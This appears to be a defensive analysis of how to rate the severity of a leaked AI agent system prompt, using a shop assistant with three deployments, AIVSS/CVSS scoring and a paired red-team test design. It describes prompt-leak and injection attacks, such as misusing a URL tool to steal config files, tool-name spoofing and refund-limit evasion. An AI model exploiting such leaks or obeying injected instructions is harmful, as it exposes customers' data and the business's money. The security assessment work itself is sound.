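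AIVSS has no factor for an agent's purpose. The recipe assistant and the insurer's fraud screener have the same tools, so their factor scores could be identical. An assessor could give the screener's leak a higher confidentiality impact in the base score, but would be relying on their own judgement, not on an AIVSS criterion. CVSS's environmental metrics would be a better place to account for purpose. OWASP mentions those metrics when it describes what system owners should contribute to an assessment, but the AIVSS formula includes only the base score from CVSS.

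A single mitigation factor covers every use an attacker could make of the leak. In Deployment C, the leak is useless for getting a refund above $200 but may still help with a false claim about a broken lamp. The factor of 0.67 reduces the score equally for both. Even perfect protection can remove only a third of the score. OWASP justifies this floor by arguing that agents are unpredictable and no tested control can fully anticipate what they will do. This reasoning applies to the lamp claim, but not to the fixed refund limit, which software checks.

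OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and expects to revise it as companies report how well their mitigations work. It also warns that a high uplift on a low base means the agent's capabilities are the main source of risk, so a company should restrict the agent before it works on the technical flaw. For Deployment B, which has a base of 2.1, following this advice leads the company to the right repair of enforcing the refund limit in the payment system instead of rewriting the prompt.

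The scores also don't separate serious cases well. All ten of OWASP's worked examples score 7.1 or higher, and seven are critical. High scores are expected because OWASP chose serious risks and assumed no mitigation. But a company that scored its agents this way could end up with many critical findings and little help in choosing which to fix first.

### Agreement between assessors

Aviv and colleagues provide the best evidence that people can apply AIVSS consistently. They asked eight people from universities and companies to rate 25 of their threats, 15 each. The raters answered the CVSS questions and scored the ten factors, and the researchers calculated the results. These fell in the same severity band as the original assessor's in 111 of 120 cases.

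This is encouraging, but the conditions favoured agreement. The researchers fixed the deployment for each threat and gave the raters two practice examples. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.80, with a confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98, so the true agreement could be moderate. The researchers also used version 0.5, in which a half-point difference on one factor changes the final score by about 0.24. In version 0.8, with a base of 2.1, the same difference changes the score by 0.38. Lowering one factor by half a point would then move Deployment C from 4.0 to 3.7, and from the medium band to the low one.

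Assessors may agree less about mitigations. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating in 60% of cases and were within one level in 96.7%. Many disagreements concerned controls that the documentation described but no automatic check enforced. In AIVSS, a difference of one level can change the severity category. With a base score of 6.9, Deployment C's score would rise from 5.6 to 7.0, which counts as high, if an assessor judged its protection partial instead of strong. Under the framework, doubtful cases get the lower rating. An assessor of the shop could likewise use 0.83, the factor for partial protection, until the shop shows that its checks work.

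Severity scoring systems can disagree widely. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, compared CVSS with three other systems on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. Any two systems agreed about as much as they would by chance, and only five flaws ranked in the top 100 of all four. Some disagreement is reasonable because the systems measure different things. One, for instance, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. CVSS tended to give higher scores to flaws that attackers later exploited, but it put more than half of the 600 in its three highest groups, so it gave little help in choosing among them.

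Scores are also hard to keep up to date. OWASP wants a new assessment whenever a change might affect the risk. Westcott counted 555 releases of OpenAI's coding agent Codex between January and mid-July 2026 and calculated that if 3% of them mattered, a company would have to rescore each flaw at least 15 times in about six months. Westcott also argues that AIVSS is realistic only for companies that build agents, because companies that only use them don't know enough about how they work. A shop that built its own assistant would know this.

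Westcott works for Spektion, a security company that sells a different approach, monitoring how software behaves while it runs. Westcott's objection that AIVSS needs a published catalogue entry to start from seems wrong, because OWASP works out a CVSS score directly for each of its ten examples, which are invented scenarios.

### Other ways to score a leak

Several researchers have proposed scores that cover more of the deployment. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that assessors should rate the model together with its context, data, tools, authority and human oversight. It bases priority on exposure, the feasibility of an attack, impact, the maturity of defences and how well the company can observe what happens. Feasibility includes the knowledge an attacker needs, so the score can account for a leak. An older OWASP method, the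 Risk Rating, comes close to this because it includes attackers' skill. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) compares it with CVSS and points out that CVSS leaves skill out. One attack in the comparison gets 4.3 (medium) from CVSS and a low rating from the OWASP method.

CVSS may underrate leaks that work through an agent's instructions. *SkillVetBench* (2026) examined skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities, and rated them on five dimensions of its own. Skills that exposed data averaged only 1.84 on CVSS 4.0, compared with 4.16 for those that let attackers inject commands. A language model acting as judge still called the data-exposing skills suspicious, because their instructions could lead an agent to send data out. This verdict is a reason to read a skill's instructions before accepting a low score, though it doesn't prove that CVSS was wrong.

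The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, launched a rating scheme for AI models called RiskRubric in September 2025 and has been extending it to agents and MCP servers. Its ratings describe a product as a whole, so they can help a company choose an agent but don't show how much risk a leak from that agent adds. OWASP is also working on decision trees, which lead an assessor to an action instead of a number.

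A leak is often only one step in an attack, so scoring each step separately can mislead. Aviv and colleagues demonstrated an attack in which a competitor gives its tool a name very similar to that of a shop's price-quoting tool. The shopping agent mistakenly sends some requests to the competitor, and each reveals the identifier of a live transaction. The competitor then uses an identifier to make the payment system's credential service act on its behalf. An identifier gives no authority by itself, and the second step fails without one. Each flaw still has its own score in the high band, and fixing either one would stop this attack.

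*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) scores the attacker's whole route instead. It draws a tree of the steps that lead to the attacker's goal in a healthcare system and bases the difficulty of each step on similar known flaws. It adds impact only at the end, according to how much harm reaching that goal would do in healthcare. The system's purpose therefore affects the score through impact, since the same steps would have a different impact in a recipe app.

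An attacker might try to steal refunds from the shop through an ordinary customer account. If the shop rates the loss of integrity as high, CVSS 3.1 gives 5.3 when the attack is complex and 6.5 when it is simple. A leak that made the complex attack simple would raise the score by 1.2, while a leak that didn't change the difficulty would leave the score unchanged. This difference is closer to added harm than anything in AIVSS, but the scores are ordinal, so it doesn't measure how much more money the shop would lose. To score the attack before the leak, the assessor also has to set aside FIRST's assumption that the attacker is well informed.

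## How to assess a leak in its deployment

An assessor can judge a leak in seven steps. The later steps take the most effort, and an assessor can skip them when the earlier ones are enough to judge the leak.

1. Assume that everyone has read the text.
2. Sort its contents by kind.
3. List every tool, permission, data source and identity the agent has.
4. Mark each rule as enforced outside the model, enforced only by the prompt, or dependent on secrecy.
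5. Name the worst effect that a reader of the text could bring about.
6. Compare how often testers succeed with and without the text.
7. Report a severity and the conditions under which it holds.

### From the leaked text to the worst effect

A leak report often contains only the lines one person managed to extract. The assessor should still judge the whole hidden context, because someone else may extract the rest. An assessor who works for the company can read the original text instead of arguing about whether the extracted copy is accurate.

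The assessor should look for credentials first, because the company should replace a leaked password before the assessment is finished. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization Guide* (2022) rates the disclosure of a credential as equal to a takeover if the credential gives an attacker total control of the affected component.

The list of tools should come from the running system, because a leaked definition may describe a tool that is switched off and may not mention which account the tool uses. In the shop's Deployment B, the assessor needs to know the largest refund that the payment system would accept from the assistant's account. OWASP counts the lack of a central list of tools, permissions and usage policies as a risk, because a company without one can't tell how exposed it is.

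To find out which rules only the prompt enforces, the assessor should bypass the model and send tool calls straight to the software behind it. If the refund limit is $200 and the payment system pays a $201 refund, only the prompt enforces the limit, even if the model has refused every such request so far. Testing through the chat can hide a missing check, because a refusal by the model and a refusal by the software may look the same to a customer.

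| Leaked line | Deployment A | Deployment B | Deployment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be friendly and brief | Nothing to protect | Nothing to protect | Nothing to protect |
| Refunds of up to $200 need no approval | No refunds to limit | Prompt only, partly dependent on secrecy | Software, partly dependent on secrecy |
| Other customers' orders are private | No orders to protect | Prompt only | Software |

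The assessor should describe the worst effect in a sentence that names a person and a loss, such as "a customer obtains other customers' home addresses through the order lookup", because a label like "data exposure" is too vague to test. The assessor should also consider tools that sound harmless. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* describes a flaw in the coding agent Windsurf that let attackers use the leaked logic of its prompt to misuse a poorly protected tool for reading web addresses and steal sensitive configuration files.

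A barrier counts only if it works. In CISA's example, attackers must log in to exploit a flaw, but that requirement offers no protection if a second, unpatched flaw gives outsiders a guest account. Similarly, outsiders can use an employee-only order lookup if they can easily obtain an employee's login.

### The paired test

The first five steps show whether a leak could help an attacker. The paired test estimates how much it does help, measured as the difference between informed and uninformed success rates. The added-harm formula uses this difference.

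The assessor turns the worst effects into tasks. For Deployment B, these might be to obtain a $900 refund, a neighbour's order, and $200 for an undamaged lamp. Testers work on a copy of the deployment that has the same model, tools and checks but invented customers. The assessor divides the testers at random into two groups and gives both everything an ordinary outsider could have, including a customer account, the shop's returns policy and any older leaked prompts. One group also gets the newly leaked text. A person can't serve in both groups, because they can't forget the instructions after reading them, but an AI attacker can if it starts each attempt with no memory of earlier ones.

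Both groups get the same amount of time and the same number of attempts and messages per attempt. A judge who doesn't know which group made an attempt checks the payment and order records to decide whether it succeeded. The assistant's claim that it has paid a refund is not enough.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain why these details matter. Two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and the measurements are valid. The researchers liken careless comparisons to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. Testers can easily make this mistake with the number of tries. An attack that works 1% of the time on a single try will work at least once in fifty tries about 39% of the time. A group given the leaked text and more tries would therefore appear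 to benefit from the leak even if the text were useless.

Comparing attacks with and without a leaked prompt can mislead if the wording of the attack also changes. Li and colleagues subtracted the success rate of an injection without the extracted prompt from the rate with it, and called the result "adversarial utility". Against chatbots running on GPT-4o, success rose from 13.33% to as much as 76.67%. But they also changed the wording of the attack, so part of the gain may come from that change. One of the older extraction methods they tested recovered only 0.34% of the prompt's important terms on average, yet its reconstructions still raised success to 40.67%. Also, the attack only made the chatbot print a harmless phrase. A better test would let attackers with and without the prompt write their own attacks, or would change only the leaked information.

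*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun et al., 2026) came closer to this design. Its automated attacker pursued 44 harmful tasks with and without hints naming the tools the agent should use, using 88 prompts in each condition. With the hints, the attacker completed its plan more often against three of the five models and less often against the other two. Its success rate rose from 25.9% to 31.7% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and fell from 49.8% to 38.6% against GPT-5.1. A separate score based mainly on the agent's tool calls rose for all five models, but by at most 5.3 points.

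Each of these rates was uncertain by 6 to 10 points either way, so the experiment was too small to detect a modest benefit. Its two measures also gave conflicting results. An assessor should therefore choose the measure of success before the test begins, and for a leak that measure should be the worst effect itself.

### How many attempts a 5-point difference needs

The shop example assumed that 10% of uninformed claims succeed and 15% of informed ones. A standard formula gives the number of attempts needed to detect such a difference:

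> attempts per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ is the uninformed success rate and p₂ the informed one. The constant 7.85 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the assumed size. For the shop, the part in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.1275 = 0.2175. Dividing by 0.05² gives 87, and multiplying by 7.85 gives 683 attempts per group, or 1,366 in all.

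With only 100 attempts per group, the same rates would produce 10 and 15 successes. The 95% interval for the difference would run from about −4 to +14 points, so the assessor couldn't tell whether the leak helped. With 683 attempts per group, the interval would run from about 1.5 to 8.5 points.

| Success without the text | Success with the text | Attempts per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 12 |
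| 10% | 20% | 197 |
| 10% | 15% | 683 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,316 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 4,671 |

A dozen attempts per group could be enough to detect a gain as large as the average in Xie, Liu and colleagues' experiment on coding agents, although the formula is rough for such small groups. The bottom rows matter for agents that resist most attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

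A sample large enough to estimate one success rate is too small to compare two rates with the same precision. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) used 384 attacks, enough to estimate one success rate to within 5 percentage points. If two groups made 384 attempts each and succeeded about half the time, the difference between their success rates would be uncertain by about 7 points either way.

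The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but one tester's attempts tend to resemble each other. If differences between testers account for 5% of the variation in results, each group of ten testers can never provide more information than 200 independent attempts, however long they work. To learn more, the assessor needs more testers, or an AI attacker that starts afresh for each attempt. Using the same tasks in both groups lets the assessor compare results task by task. An average gain of 5 points may consist of 15 points on the false lamp claim and nothing on the other two tasks.

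If neither group ever succeeds, the number of attempts determines what the assessor can conclude. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that 299 straight failures are enough to rule out a 1% success rate at the usual 5% significance level. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000. For a rare but disastrous effect, such as deletion of the customer database, a test of ordinary size with no successes is therefore weak evidence for a low rating, and the assessor should look for a software check that prevents the effect.

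Kaur also shows that a skilled attack can provide far more evidence than a long list of fixed prompts. In a hypothetical example, an attack campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a weak system and 10% of the time against a strong one. One failed campaign then provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean results from a passive test that looks for a one-in-a-thousand fault. The example suggests that testers who adapt to the agent's replies are more useful than fixed prompts.

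### Model findings for the three deployments

The findings below are for the same four leaked sentences. The test results in them are invented.

> The leak in Deployment A has low severity. The text contains a persona, a refund limit and a privacy rule, but no credentials. The assistant has no tools and no access to orders or payments, so someone who reads the text can only make the assistant write false or embarrassing replies. This rating holds while the assistant has no tools and the shop does not honour refunds the assistant promises.

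> The leak in Deployment B is rated medium. The assistant can look up any order and pay refunds, and only the prompt limits which orders it looks up and which refunds it pays. Informed testers succeeded in 102 of 683 attempts and uninformed testers in 68 of 683, a difference of 5 percentage points (95% interval 1.5 to 8.5). The worst effect is the disclosure of other customers' addresses, which the shop cannot undo. This rating applies to the current tools, customers and model. The missing software checks are a separate finding, rated high.

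The leak in Deployment C has low severity. When the assessor sent requests directly to the shop's systems, the payment system held a $201 refund for approval, and the order system returned nothing for another customer's order. The leaked instructions can still help someone make a false refund claim of up to $200, but customers can learn that limit by asking the assistant. The rating holds as long as both systems take the customer's identity from the login.

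In the finding for B, the leak has a lower rating than the missing checks because testers who had not seen the leaked instructions still succeeded in 10% of attempts. A manager who saw only one rating might order a new prompt and leave the refund tool unchanged.

Unlike the AIVSS scores, these ratings don't put A's leak above C's. A company that must report AIVSS scores could attach findings like these to them.

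### When an assessment expires

If the shop gives Deployment A a refund tool with no built-in limit, the leak becomes more severe even though the prompt hasn't changed. The developer who adds the tool may not know that the prompt has leaked. An assessment should therefore list the changes that would make it out of date.

| Change | Possible effect on severity |
|---|---|
| A new tool, or a new function in an old one | A useless rule becomes worth evading |
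| A wider permission or a different account | Software accepts requests it used to reject |
| A new data source or memory | There is more to steal, or a new way to plant instructions |
| A new user group | People with other interests can reach the agent |
| A new model | The same attack succeeds more or less often |
| New hidden text or a changed rule | The old sorting and marking no longer apply |
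| A new attack method, or signs that someone is using the leak | The estimated success rates are out of date |

Opening an agent to a new user group can matter as much as giving it a new tool. If the shop moves Deployment B from employee-only use to its public website, the tools and text stay the same, but dishonest customers can now reach the refund tool.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that resistance depended more on a model's family and training than on its capability, so a newer or more capable model is not necessarily safer. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also worked on others 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that worked on less resistant models rarely worked on more resistant ones. A shop that switches to a less resistant model may therefore be exposed to existing attacks.

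A change doesn't always require a full reassessment. If the shop changes only the model, the contents and the software checks stay the same, so the assessor can probably keep Deployment C's low rating with little extra work. Deployment B's rating depends on how the model behaves, so the assessor has to repeat the paired test. Each assessment should also carry a date, as CISA advises for answers about whether attackers are exploiting a flaw.

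### Decision trees

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) leads an assessor through a few questions to an action, which a severity band doesn't provide. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created SSVC with CISA in 2019, according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*.

CISA's own decision tree has four outcomes, which depend on whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, whether it gives them partial or total control, and how much it could affect essential public functions and people's well-being. "Track" means repairing the flaw on the ordinary timetable, and "Track*" means also watching it more closely. "Attend" means involving supervisors and repairing it sooner, and "Act" means involving senior leaders and repairing it as soon as possible.

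Suppose dishonest customers are already using the leaked refund limit against Deployment B. Exploitation is active, but each claimant needs an account and a real order, which probably counts as a barrier to automation. The attacker gains only partial control. A shop provides no essential public function, and the tree counts financial harm as material only if it would probably bankrupt several people. The outcome is "Track", or "Attend" if attackers could automate the claims.

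"Track" is a mild answer for a shop that is losing thousands of dollars, but CISA designed this tree for governments and critical infrastructure. It refers organisations with other missions to the institute's other trees. The Software Engineering Institute built the method on the premise that the people who manage vulnerabilities are diverse. A shop could write its own tree from the marks it has already given the leaked text:

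| Question | Action if yes |
|---|---|
| Does the text contain a working credential? | Replace it at once and check how people have used it |
| Does only the prompt protect money, data or systems? | Restrict the tool until software enforces the rule |
| Does a rule depend on secrecy? | Change the rule, or add checks that its readers can't predict |
| None of these? | Record the leak and wait for a change that requires reassessment |

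The last row applies to deployment A, and the third applies to deployment C. The second and third rows both apply to deployment B, because a leak can require more than one repair.

OWASP plans to combine SSVC with AIVSS. A prototype tool, *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, marks each of ten AIVSS risks as present, absent, unsure or not yet evaluated in a system, links the system to known flaws, and sorts the results without adding scores together. The "unsure" label is useful because CISA's tree has no such option and requires a reasonable assumption instead. But the tool sorts by this status before severity, so a minor flaw linked to a confirmed risk ranks above a critical flaw linked to a risk that nobody has evaluated. A company could therefore make a critical flaw rank lower by leaving the risk unevaluated.

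### An inventory of the agent

Listing an agent's tools by hand is slow, and the list soon goes out of date. The Agent Control Standard, launched in May 2026, includes a machine-readable inventory called the Agent Bill of Materials. The standard mainly defines points at which software can allow, deny or modify an agent's action before it takes effect. It is free to use, and OWASP has since adopted it into its generative AI security project, according to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*.

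OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM* lists what the inventory contains: software packages, models, tools, knowledge sources, memory, and the other agents and MCP servers that the agent can use. Each tool has a name, a description and an endpoint, the address where the agent calls it. The inventory should update whenever an agent, server, tool, model, knowledge source or memory is added or removed, or its capabilities change. A company could connect these updates to its leak assessments, so that a new refund tool automatically reopens the finding for Deployment A.

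The inventory would cover only part of what an assessor needs, because its listed fields don't include the account a tool uses, that account's permissions, who can reach the agent, or where each rule is enforced. Deployments B and C could have identical entries if the shop enforced C's limits inside the payment and order systems. The launch statement mentions separate work on agents' identities, which may fill one of these gaps.

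The Agent Control Standard is also at an early stage. According to its repository, version 0.1 is a public preview, and software to export the inventory to established formats is planned for version 2. Pillar Security, which contributes to the standard, describes the live inventory as an optional layer above a small mandatory core. An agent can therefore follow the standard without producing an inventory, so an assessor should ask for the inventory itself.

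### The cost of assessing each deployment

A fixed rating, such as Bugcrowd's default, is predictable and takes little work to assign. A researcher knows roughly how the company will treat a report, two assessors will give the same rating, and neither needs access to the company's payment system. These advantages matter to a programme that handles thousands of reports from strangers.

The full procedure can cost more than the leak. At ten minutes each, the 1,366 attempts in the shop's paired test would take a person about 228 hours. At $60 an hour, that is $13,660, more than the $10,000 the leak added in the example. The shop would do better to spend the money on software checks, which it needs regardless of the test's result. An AI attacker would be cheaper, but its results might underestimate what a determined person could do.

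The paired test is worth running when the result could change a decision. For example, the developer of a coding agent may need to know whether hiding the instructions protects anyone, and a company and a researcher may need the measurement when they disagree about a bounty. For a simple assistant, the first five steps need only the prompt, the list of tools and a few direct requests to the software behind those tools. These steps would change the rating of A's leak from Bugcrowd's default to low.

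A fixed severity rating works best as a provisional one until someone checks the deployment. A software supplier that can't inspect its customers' deployments can publish the conditions that would raise or lower the rating. The Open WebUI advisory, for example, could have listed the leak as minor if an administrator's prompts held only a greeting and urgent if they held a password.
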